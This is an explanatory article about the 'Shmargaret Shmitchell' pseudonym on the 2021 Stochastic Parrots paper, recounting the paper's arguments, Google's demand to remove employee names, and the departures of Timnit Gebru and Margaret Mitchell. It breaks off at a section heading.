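# The "Shmargaret Shmitchell" byline on the Stochastic Parrots paper

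## The paper, its seven authors and the invented name

"Shmargaret Shmitchell" is the fourth author named on Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the risks of large language models. The name stands for Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. In November 2020, Google demanded that its employees on the paper withdraw it or remove their names, and Mitchell still worked there when the final text was due.

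### What the paper argued

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict words, either the next one in a sentence or a missing one. Engineers had used such programs in speech recognition and translation systems since the early 1980s, but by 2020 they had become much larger. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, trained on 570 gigabytes, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent prose. Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters, came out just in time for the paper's comparison of models.

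Bender and colleagues gathered other researchers' findings about the problems caused by the growth of language models, and ran no experiments of their own. One training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Climate change first harms places such as the Maldives, yet nobody was building models of this kind for the country's language, Dhivehi. The price of training also shuts out research groups without a large company's budget. Text from the web over-represents the people who write most of it. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men in a 2016 survey, and a model trained on such text repeats its stereotypes and abuse. Nobody can trace these problems in a collection too large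 to document, so the authors proposed collecting only as much text as a project has the budget to document. They also doubted that high scores on tests of language understanding meant much, since a model learns only from the form of words. They compared a language model to a parrot because it strings together pieces of language from its training text by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance), "without any reference to meaning". People still read meaning into the result, and may assume it comes from somebody who is accountable for its truth.

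Some sympathetic readers still disliked the framing. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing (computing that deals with human language), endorsed most of the content in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) but thought size was the wrong target. He argued that a small model trained on bad text is a parrot too, and that people might conclude from the title that small models are safe. He is about half right, because the authors' worry about biased text applies at any size, but their worry about documentation grows with the amount of training data, which they counted as part of a model's size.

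Goldberg also accused them of taking a political position on how a model ought to speak without acknowledging that it was political. He pointed out that a model trained without slurs cannot recognise them. Two readers replied beneath his post that the authors had not prescribed how a model should speak. The wording mostly supports those readers, since the passage Goldberg objected to describes what follows *if* somebody releases a model's output. Other critics complained that the authors had left out the benefits. Bender answered in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) that most work in the field covers little besides the benefits, and that she and her co-authors had set out to collect the risks.

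### A month's work by seven people

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she directs a master's programme in computational linguistics. Timnit Gebru came to the United States as a teenage refugee, worked as an engineer at Apple and then researched computer vision at Stanford before joining Google, where she and Mitchell ran the Ethical AI team. Mitchell had moved to Google from Microsoft's research arm in 2016. She and Gebru had already worked with others on "model cards", short documents that describe for users what a model is suited to do.

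According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, had encouraged Gebru to think about the possible downsides of large language models. In early September 2020, Gebru sent Bender a private message on Twitter asking whether she had written or knew of any papers on the subject. Bender told the rest of the story on a machine-learning podcast, in Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender*. She knew of no such paper, but she listed five or six concerns off the top of her head. A day or so later, she wrote back that the list looked like an outline for a paper and asked whether Gebru wanted to write it.

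Bender brought in Angelina McMillan-Major, whom the University of Washington described as a doctoral student in linguistics. Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of their team. The seven were never all on a call together. They wrote in a shared online editor, on top of their ordinary work. They finished in about a month because each already knew a different part of the literature.

They were writing for the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs every year. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and FAccT's reviewers do not know who wrote the submissions. The deadline was 7 October according to the slides in Bender (2022), a talk on the paper titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, but on the podcast she thought it was the 8th. The Google authors first got approval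 through the company's internal publication review. The group also sent the paper to more than 30 people for comment while the conference's reviewers had it.

None of them seems to have expected trouble from Google. Bender told Weights & Biases that they expected to annoy some people at OpenAI, since GPT-3 was their running example. They thought people would remember the paper for the parrot emoji at the end of its title.

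### The four names in print

The published paper opens with four author entries, each with a name, an e-mail address and an affiliation. Bender and McMillan-Major have university addresses. Gebru was a Google employee when she wrote her share, but she left the company in December, in circumstances that she and Google describe differently. Her entry lists Black in AI, an organisation she co-founded for Black researchers in the field. An asterisk marks her and Bender as joint first authors. The fourth entry is Shmargaret Shmitchell, with a Gmail address in the same name, presumably opened for the purpose, and the affiliation "The Aether". It is the only entry without a city.

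The aether was the invisible medium that physicists once thought filled all space, and in everyday English something that comes out of the ether comes from nowhere in particular. The author was a Google employee who could not name her employer, so she may have given "the Aether" as her affiliation simply to mean nowhere. But the word had already come up in this dispute. When Google's objections to the paper reached Gebru in November, nobody would tell her who had made them, and Simonite reports that she titled her written reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". The Aether affiliation followed two months later and looks like a deliberate reference to that title, though none of the authors is on record as confirming it.

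The name plays on shm-reduplication, a pattern that English took from Yiddish. To dismiss something, a speaker says the word and then repeats it with *shm-* in place of its opening consonants, as in "fancy-shmancy" or "deadline, shmeadline". Both of Mitchell's names begin with *m*, so the change only adds "sh" to the front of each and leaves the real name intact. The byline gives only the second half of the pattern and omits the first, which would be the plain "Margaret Mitchell" that Google would not allow.

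Any mockery in the name is presumably aimed at the rule rather than at Mitchell, though that too is an inference. Bender, a linguist, almost certainly noticed the pattern, but when she told the story on the podcast she explained why Mitchell needed another name without saying why it was this one.

### Counting the authors

In the paper's acknowledgements, Bender and colleagues state that it is the work of seven authors, and that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". They do not name the employer or say how many people this affected. The byline has four names, so three contributors are missing from it. A fourth, Mitchell, also had to remove her name but is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

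The next paragraph of the acknowledgements lists 26 people thanked for comments and discussion, alphabetically by first name. The list includes Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, without distinguishing them from the other 23. Mitchell is not on it, as one would expect if she was already in the byline.

Bender publicly identified those three commenters as co-authors. In her slides for a talk on 29 September 2021, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), she described the paper as joint work with Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson. She repeated the list a year later. Beside each of the three unlisted names she put some of that person's earlier publications. A few of these overlap with the paper's argument, though the overlap doesn't show who drafted which passage. Díaz, for example, had co-written a study of how older bloggers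 write about ageism, and the paper cites research on such blogs when it gives them as an example of writing that a web-scraped collection is likely to miss.

| Contributor | Employer in September 2020 | Credit in the printed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | University of Washington | Joint first author |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Joint first author, under Black in AI |
| Angelina McMillan-Major | University of Washington | Third author |
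| Margaret Mitchell | Google | Fourth author, as Shmargaret Shmitchell |
| Vinodkumar Prabhakaran | Google | Thanked for comments |
| Mark Díaz | Google | Thanked for comments |
| Ben Hutchinson | Google | Thanked for comments |

Some sources give other numbers of authors. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* gives four for the October 2020 submission, but that is the count from the final byline, and Google had not yet objected to the paper in October. The figure of six goes back at least to MIT Technology Review (2020), which reported on 4 December that the paper had six co-authors, four of them Google researchers, and withheld names at Bender's request because she feared repercussions for them. Those numbers fit if the six are everyone except Gebru, who had just lost her job: Bender and McMillan-Major from the university, and Mitchell, Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson from Google.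 If so, the magazine was right and later readers mistook six for the total. This is a guess at what the reporter meant, but the case for seven does not depend on it, because the listed authors published that number themselves and Bender has since given all seven names.

### How the identity is known

The pseudonym was never meant to conceal Mitchell's identity. A blog essay, *The stochastic masquerade*, named Mitchell as the person behind the "wonderful pseudonym" while the paper was circulating before its formal publication.

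The fullest explanation from a co-author is the one Bender gave Weights & Biases. Gebru's employment at Google ended early enough for her to put her own name back on the paper. Google fired Mitchell only after the final version was done, which Bender said is why the fourth author is Shmargaret Shmitchell. Near the end, the paper calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", meaning that nobody should go ahead with it before understanding its effects on society. In her May 2026 post *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender wrote that, as she remembered it, both the insight and its phrasing came from "Margaret Mitchell (aka Shmargaret)".

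All of this comes from Bender. Mitchell came closest to confirming it herself in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited the paper and its authors objected to how the letter used it. They replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. "Listed authors" can only mean the four in the byline, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* named the four signatories as Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. By signing, Mitchell claimed the fourth place as hers. She had helped organise an online event for the paper's second anniversary earlier that month, and she was still defending its central metaphor in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell 2026).

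### When the name first appeared

The conference's deadline for final versions was 22 January 2021, and Bender noted on her slides that the paper still could not carry the names of anyone at Google at that point. The authors were still working on it on 21 January, when they consulted a web page cited in one footnote. Bender then put the finished paper on her website and posted a link on Twitter.

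In his critique, dated 23 January, Goldberg wrote that the final version of the paper was out and listed its authors as Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell. This is the earliest datable public use of the name Shmitchell. He later edited the page, so its present wording may not exactly match what he first posted, but he marked his additions of 24 January as updates, and a reader had already commented on the 23rd. The name therefore became public within a day or so of the deadline, more than five weeks before the ACM published the paper on 1 March. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, ten days before publication but about four weeks after the name appeared, so her firing could not have prompted the byline.

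## Google's demand to remove names, and Timnit Gebru's departure

Google approved the paper about six weeks before objecting to it. According to Vice, Gebru submitted it for internal publication review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, which fits Bender's recollection that the conference deadline was the 8th. VentureBeat reported that Google employees who defended Gebru in December said a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had first approved it in September. They may have meant an earlier, less formal step, since the authors were still writing that month.

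Gebru told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before the writing began and heard nothing for two months except requests for updates, according to her email in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean also knew about the paper, and wrote to her on 20 October that he wanted to see a draft and "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Tiku, in *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI*.

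### The order and the list of faults

On Thursday 19 November, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research and Bengio's superior, told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. (People at Google said "retract", but the paper had not yet been published, so this would only have meant withdrawing it from the conference.) Gebru told Simonite that Kacholia said product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia was vague about their objections.

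Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. Simonite's account of the document relies on Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time. The unnamed critics proposed no specific edits. They complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology, and they said all of Google's own uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems it described. Google later explained the secrecy by saying that managers were afraid Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

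Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". "The Aether" in the printed byline seems to echo this title. She answered the criticisms she had been able to gather and asked how the authors could revise the paper instead of dropping it. She sent the reply on Friday 27 November, writing that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders", as she recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). On Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names. By Gebru's account, Kacholia did not engage with the reply at all.

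### Two emails and Kacholia's answer

Gebru was on a cross-country road trip by then. On Tuesday 1 December she sent two emails.

She addressed one to Kacholia, offering to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. She told CNN Business, in *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, that she had also asked for meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. In Simonite's account, the offer covered only her own name, so it would not have settled what happened to the other four Google authors.

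Gebru sent the other email to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list inside Google Brain, the AI laboratory her team belonged to. Colleagues there had been working on a document about how few women the organisation had hired. By Gebru's figure, women made up about 14 percent of that year's hires. She told her colleagues to stop writing such documents, because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and to think about what pressure people outside Google could apply. She also described the order to retract the paper and asked whether anyone had ever heard of getting feedback "through a privileged and confidential document to HR".

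Kacholia replied on the night of 2 December. Gebru, who had reached Austin, first heard the news from one of her staff, who asked whether she had resigned, and then found Kacholia's email in her personal inbox. Kacholia rejected the conditions and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* attributed this email to Dean, but Simonite names Kacholia in a later and more detailed account.

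Losing her job left Gebru free to sign the paper, but her four Google co-authors were still bound by the order.

### What each option would have done for Google

Of the two options Kacholia gave, only withdrawal would have kept the text from readers, including the parts by Bender and McMillan-Major, who did not work for Google. Google had a commercial reason to want that. It told CNN Business that by late 2020 it was using this kind of model on nearly all English-language search queries.

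Removing the names would have left the same text for anyone to read, but it would have distanced Google from the paper. Critics could no longer have quoted it as the view of the company's own scientists, and nobody could have taken its publication as a sign that Google had vouched for it.

Google's demand to remove names fits poorly with Dean's later explanation that the paper was not good enough. Removing five names would not supply a missing reference, and any gaps likely to mislead readers would mislead them just as much under Bender's name. A company may still refuse to put its name to work it thinks poor, so the demand is compatible with concern about quality as well as concern about products. It is much harder to reconcile with a wish to improve the paper, since neither withdrawing it nor removing the names would have let the authors revise it.

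The evidence that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper is stronger than the evidence that it gave her the option of removing names instead. Gebru and Google both said that the company had asked her to withdraw it, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Dean did not mention name removal in his email to staff, and neither did Gebru in hers. However, Gebru described that option in interviews from 3 December onwards, her colleagues repeated it in a public letter, and Tiku, who drew on internal emails and documents, reported it as fact. The printed acknowledgements, which attribute the missing names to an employer, also support her account.

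### Dean's case against the paper

Dean made Google's case in an email to research staff on 3 December, which he later put online. The most detailed reply came on 7 December from Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees who had organised a mass walkout in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Dean first wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one only a day before the deadline and then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. The employees answered with data from Google's review system. According to Vice's summary, most approvals came right before a deadline, and 41 percent came after it. Gebru told CNN Business that two weeks was not a requirement. Her team had looked at 140 recent papers and found that most had been submitted and approved within a day. Those figures come from Gebru's side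 of the dispute, but they are specific, and Dean offered none on how often Google enforced its rule. He also conceded that the paper "was approved for submission". A late submission might justify a second look in November, but it is a poor reason for refusing to let the authors change anything, particularly when, as the employees pointed out, the deadline for final versions was still over a month away.

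He also objected that the draft "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised the problem of bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it. A reporter for MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and checked this criticism in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. The draft had 128 references, including several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper to run and others to measure bias. The authors argued that these efforts had not gone far enough.

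That check answers only part of Dean's complaint, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it. He may also have had other efficiency research in mind, but he did not name any paper that the authors should have cited. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. The authors had also sought criticism. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that they chose commenters from four groups: people who built large language models, people who used them, people who worked on their biases and people likely to disagree with the paper. The employees counted nearly 30 colleagues who had assessed the paper, while Gebru and Bender both said the authors had consulted more than 30 researchers. Even that many readers could have missed something, but it is hard to believe that the authors were trying to avoid the other side's evidence.

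Dean concluded that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, found this odd. He wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Employees also told Tiku that papers praising large language models got less scrutiny than papers about their shortcomings. The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper. Dean could still have been right, since a company may set a higher standard than a conference, and the authors kept revising the paper after the draft he judged. But Dean had written that Google aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals in rigour, and a journal sends authors the reviewers' comments and normally lets them correct an incomplete bibliography.

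Dean and the employees also disagreed about whether the authors had received feedback. Dean wrote that they had, while the employees complained that the company's leaders had given them nothing in writing. These statements could both be true if Bengio read the document aloud.

### Who ordered it, and why

Dean accepted responsibility for himself and Kacholia, calling the decision one "that Megan and I ultimately made". His statement does not establish who first objected to the paper or who wrote the document that Bengio read out. Gebru suspected certain vice presidents, whom she did not name, and told MIT Technology Review that she could not imagine Dean starting it, although he had signed off on her firing. Supporters petitioned for an explanation, gathering more than 1,400 signatures by 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google employees. Six months later, Simonite wrote that it was still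 unclear who had decided to suppress the paper or why.

Many of Gebru's colleagues suspected commercial motives. One employee familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. On 16 December, members of the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that their research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests" (Fortune, 2020). The document read to Gebru offers some support for the suspicion of commercial motives, because critics worried only about missing references would have had little reason to defend Google's products. But its contents are known only through her notes. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute in New York, went well beyond the evidence when she told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used research censorship to retaliate against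 Gebru.

Others blamed conflicts within the company. Some told Simonite that rival responsible AI groups, with closer ties to product teams, resented Gebru's team for moving into their territory. Gebru had also clashed repeatedly with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees. "Maybe the paper was an excuse," she told VentureBeat, adding that the company might also have been sensitive about BERT, the language model in its search engine.

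### "Resigned" or "fired"

Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. By Dean's account, she set conditions for staying and wrote that if Google did not meet them she "would leave Google and work on an end date". The answer was, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." On this reading, she chose to leave, and Google only declined her terms and brought the date forward. Her own early description gives this some support. According to Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, she told Bloomberg on 3 December that she had said she would resign after a transition period if the company did not address her concerns.

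Gebru says she had opened a negotiation. If Google refused to explain itself, she would talk to her manager about "a last date", as quoted by Alabama Public Radio. She had not set that date and wanted to discuss it after her holiday. Her manager, Bengio, who would have had to agree to the date, knew of no resignation, according to Vice. "They're saying I resigned, but I obviously didn't," Gebru told NPR (2020). Her team said Google had "resignated" her, a word they made up to describe what had happened.

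"Fired" is the more accurate word for what happened to Gebru on 2 December, and Kacholia's own wording supports it. By writing that the employment should end "faster than your email reflects", Kacholia acknowledged that Gebru had proposed to leave later. She then gave a separate reason for the hurry, the email to the mailing list, and misconduct is a reason to dismiss someone, not to accept a resignation. Google was entitled to take Gebru's threat to resign seriously, but Google decided to end her job that day.

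Vice also reported that, under California law, a worker who gives notice with a leaving date and then loses the job immediately counts as fired. It cited no statute, and the rule as described doesn't fit Gebru's case well, because she had not given a date.

Dean told staff that Gebru, in her email to the mailing list, had asked hundreds of people to stop work on diversity programmes. She did tell them to stop writing documents and called the company's diversity targets pointless, though her stated aim was to get them to focus on holding leaders to account. A company could reasonably object to a manager sending staff such an email, but that objection has nothing to do with whether the paper was fit to publish.

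### The "sensitive topics" review

On 23 December, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reported that Google had added a further review for research papers. Three current employees said the policy had begun in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, including face analysis, the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation, and bias in Google's own services. The list also included the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19 and self-driving cars. The standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, which matches Le Roux's experience.

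Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through this extra review. If the policy applied, Gebru had met at least part of its requirements by telling the public relations and policy staff about the project in advance.

In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from real problems. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead says that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. Another paper's authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, according to a source. A third group had found that language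 models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They removed a passage on the legal risks after a review that involved more than 100 email exchanges.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Google had watered down her team's results before by objecting to particular wording, and she assumed it would try the same with this paper. The researchers in Reuters' examples published their papers with sentences removed, but Kacholia never told Gebru which sentences to change.

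Like the Stochastic Parrots paper, the recommendation study appeared without credit to the Google researchers who had worked on it. Reuters could not find out why. Mitchell, who still worked at Google, was one of four staff researchers who told Reuters that the company was starting to interfere with studies of possible harms. She said on the record that if Google blocked appropriate research for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

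## Margaret Mitchell's suspension and firing

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell led the Ethical AI team alone and publicly criticised Google while still working there. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she pinned to her Twitter profile a link to a document in which she blamed Gebru's firing on racism and sexism at the company. She also joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which employees of Google and its parent company had founded that January, partly because of how Google had treated Gebru.

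She had been raising such complaints with managers for years. Simonite reports that she told Dean her performance reviews had unfairly described her as uncollaborative and kept her from getting promotions and raises, and that he eventually let her change supervisors. In 2019, she and Gebru helped circulate an internal document describing women in Google's research teams as "punching bags".

Mitchell argued more diplomatically for the Stochastic Parrots paper, telling executives that publishing it would help Google show it could police itself. Simonite doesn't date this appeal, so Mitchell may have made it before Gebru left. It didn't work, since the paper still could not carry Google employees' names in January.

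### The script and the locked account

Mitchell had kept notes in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a short program to retrieve them. Axios' *Scoop* (2021), citing one source, reported that she was searching her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Kahn attributes much the same explanation to Mitchell, so nobody seems to dispute that she ran an automated search.

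It is much less clear what left the company. Google told Axios that its security systems had automatically locked an account after it "exfiltrated thousands of files" (copied them out of Google's network) and shared them with several outside accounts. Google did not say what the files were or who owned the outside accounts. A script that collects old emails could easily copy thousands of them, so the number is weak evidence of how sensitive the files were. But Mitchell could have searched her email without sending anything outside Google, and her explanation, as Kahn reports it, doesn't address that part of the accusation.

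Gebru tweeted on Tuesday 19 January that Mitchell's work email did not seem to be working. Google appears to have issued its statement the same day. It wrote that its systems had detected the problem "yesterday", which would be Monday the 18th. Reuters, in a report that NDTV republished, dates the start of the investigation to the 19th. Simonite dates Google's announcement to the 20th.

The difference of a day matters because Mitchell also tweeted about Google on the Tuesday. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was planning to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges after April Curley, a former recruiter, said Google had fired her for complaining about its record on race and gender. Mitchell wrote that a company with a habit of alienating Black women could try to undo the damage or "find more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)". If Google's dates are right, its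 systems had flagged her account before she posted this, so the tweet cannot have caused the lock.

According to Engadget's *Google is investigating an AI researcher over the handling of sensitive data*, the union accused Google of trying to tarnish Mitchell's reputation with claims that were still under investigation. That was a fair complaint. Google's statement didn't name her, but the company gave it to journalists who were asking about her, long before the investigation ended.

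### Google's grounds and her lawyers' answer

Mitchell was still locked out a month later. On Friday 19 February, Google research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer called her team to a meeting at short notice and told them Google had fired her. They gave little explanation, according to Reuters' source. Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired." Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that a minute earlier she had written that Gebru's firing caused "a domino effect of trauma" and that she believed Google was increasingly punishing the team for it.

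Google said that a review of Mitchell's conduct had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* quotes the statement in full. The company told Reuters that it had followed the recommendations of its investigators and a review committee. In January, Google had not accused her of removing private data.

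Mitchell's lawyers issued a press release saying that Google had fired her after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google". She had raised such concerns both inside the company and in public. In the words Simonite quotes from the release, the lawyers do not state that Google fired her because she raised them, or deny that she removed files.

The two accounts are compatible. Notes on discriminatory incidents at work would probably include internal correspondence and personal details about colleagues, so Google and the lawyers may have been describing the same material. If Mitchell did send it outside the company, Google had a plausible reason to dismiss her. Whether it was the real reason depends largely on how Google treated other managers who did the same, and neither side has offered evidence on that. Alex Hanna, a member of the team, accused Google of running a "smear campaign"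 against Mitchell and Gebru. Google declined to comment.

### What Mitchell has said since

On the evening of the firing, Mitchell said she would soon comment publicly, according to The New York Times' *A second Google A.I. researcher says the company fired her*. The fullest later statement available is her testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In her written evidence, *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), she credited the "kindness and support of Google executives" with letting her start the Ethical AI team, named the Stochastic Parrots paper as one she had co-authored, and then turned to her next job without mentioning how she had left Google.

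Mitchell did discuss retaliation in general terms. She wrote that a company can easily punish a whistleblower and claim in law that it has not, especially where it can dismiss staff without giving a reason. She told senators under oath that anyone thinking of whistleblowing was alone against a rich company "with lawyers who are set up to harm you", according to the hearing record in Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. She had needed to teach herself when a disclosure counts as whistleblowing and when it breaks a confidentiality agreement. She did not present any of this as a description of early 2021.

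The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told the hearing that all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns. He was wrong about Mitchell, who did not choose to leave, but she didn't correct him in her reply.

Mitchell does not appear to have sued Google over her dismissal, and no settlement or official finding about it is publicly known. Curley did sue, and the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Google settles racial discrimination lawsuit for $50 million* reports the settlement. Her case concerned the hiring, pay and promotion of Black employees, so it did not resolve any questions about Mitchell's dismissal.

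### Did Google fire her for the paper or the name?

People often say that Google fired Mitchell over the Stochastic Parrots paper. A post titled "Stochastic Parrots" on the linguistics blog Language Log presents her firing and Timnit Gebru's as the result of the paper's review.

The paper started the conflict. If Google had approved it, Gebru would probably have kept her job that December, and Mitchell would have had much less reason to search her email for evidence. But that does not mean Google fired Mitchell for co-writing it. Google objected to its employees' names on the paper in November, and she kept her job for three months after that. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson also worked on it, and there are no reports that Google dismissed any of them. The obvious differences between Mitchell and those three are her prominence as a critic and the script she used to search her email.

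The case that the pseudonym was the cause is weaker still. Google had locked Mitchell's account by 19 January, and the earliest datable public use of "Shmitchell" is from 23 January. The name could have prompted the investigation only if somebody at Google had seen the final text before its release. By the time of the firing, the name had been public for about four weeks, so the executives involved could have noticed it and taken offence, but no evidence has emerged that they did.

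Google's statement mentioned neither the paper nor the byline, but this is weak evidence that they played no role, because a company punishing an author would be unlikely to say so. The dates can rule out causes that came too late without establishing the decision-makers' motives. On the available evidence, the dispute began with the paper, and there is no good reason to think the byline played any part.

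Both firings came before the ACM published the paper on 1 March, although the text was already online when Google fired Mitchell.

### A new head, an apology and new rules

On 18 February, the day before the firing, Google put Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive, in charge of a new organisation for responsible AI. It took in about 100 engineers from ten teams, including Ethical AI, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. Gebru had mentioned the Stochastic Parrots paper to Croak in the autumn. Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

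Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that Hanna said the reorganisation had pushed out Samy Bengio, who managed both women. Bengio later quit Google after 14 years and joined Apple.

On the day Google fired Mitchell, Pichai announced further changes by email at the end of the company's internal investigation into Gebru's exit. Google did not release the findings. Dean wrote in the email, "I understand we could have and should have handled the situation with more sensitivity", according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. He said he was sorry and acknowledged that Google's behaviour had led some female and Black employees to question whether they belonged there, but he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

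Google announced that it would partly base executives' performance reviews on diversity goals and double the number of human resources staff who worked on keeping employees. The first change partly addressed Gebru's complaint that nobody in charge was accountable for diversity. The company also announced a policy on handling sensitive departures on the same day it dismissed Mitchell after a month-long lockout.

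Dean also promised a simpler process for approving research papers. He admitted that the existing one had too many intersecting parts and that it wasn't always clear which research counted as "sensitive". Yet in December he had complained that the Stochastic Parrots authors had not followed that process. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Dean also left open whether the ethics researchers could criticise the technology in Google's own products.

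Some researchers already thought the lawyers had too much say. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on another paper about language models, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

### FAccT suspends Google's sponsorship

Gebru had co-founded the conference that accepted the paper, and Mitchell was one of its programme co-chairs, according to Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers. The database gives 26 February, a week after Mitchell's firing, as the date the organisers decided to drop Google as a sponsor.

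Michael Ekstrand, one of the conference's organisers, told Times Higher Education (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*, 2021) that they had decided to "pause the sponsorship relationship" with Google while they reviewed their policy, and that the company could apply the following year on the same terms as anyone else. He said the pause was in the community's best interests. The timing suggests that the two women's departures strongly influenced the decision, though his quoted explanation names neither of them. DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same parent company as Google, was also among the conference's sponsors.

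Luke Stark, who studies AI's effects on society at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant in protest, according to Simonite. When he applied in December, he had seen the Ethical AI team as a strong example of what researchers inside a company could do. In May, Dean admitted to CNET that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Mitchell had argued that publishing the paper would help Google's case for policing itself, but by then the attempt to suppress it was hurting that case.

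### The 2022 citation and Mitchell's later work

Google had tried to remove its employees' names from the disputed work, but about a year after the firing, Google researchers cited it in a paper of their own. Bender's collection of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a Bloomberg story from 5 April 2022 headlined "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm". The citation is not an endorsement, nor does it show that Dean had changed his mind about the work's quality.

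Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, an AI start-up that she described to the Senate as focused on open science. When she testified in September 2024, she was a researcher and the chief ethics scientist there. She wrote that the job had allowed her, for the first time, to study how AI development connects to public policy.

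## What the pseudonym means for credit, responsibility and protest

Mitchell told the Senate that she had co-authored the Stochastic Parrots paper, although its byline lists her as Shmargaret Shmitchell. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson do not appear in the byline at all. All four had to take their names off, but Mitchell lost much less credit than the other three.

### Ways of leaving a name off

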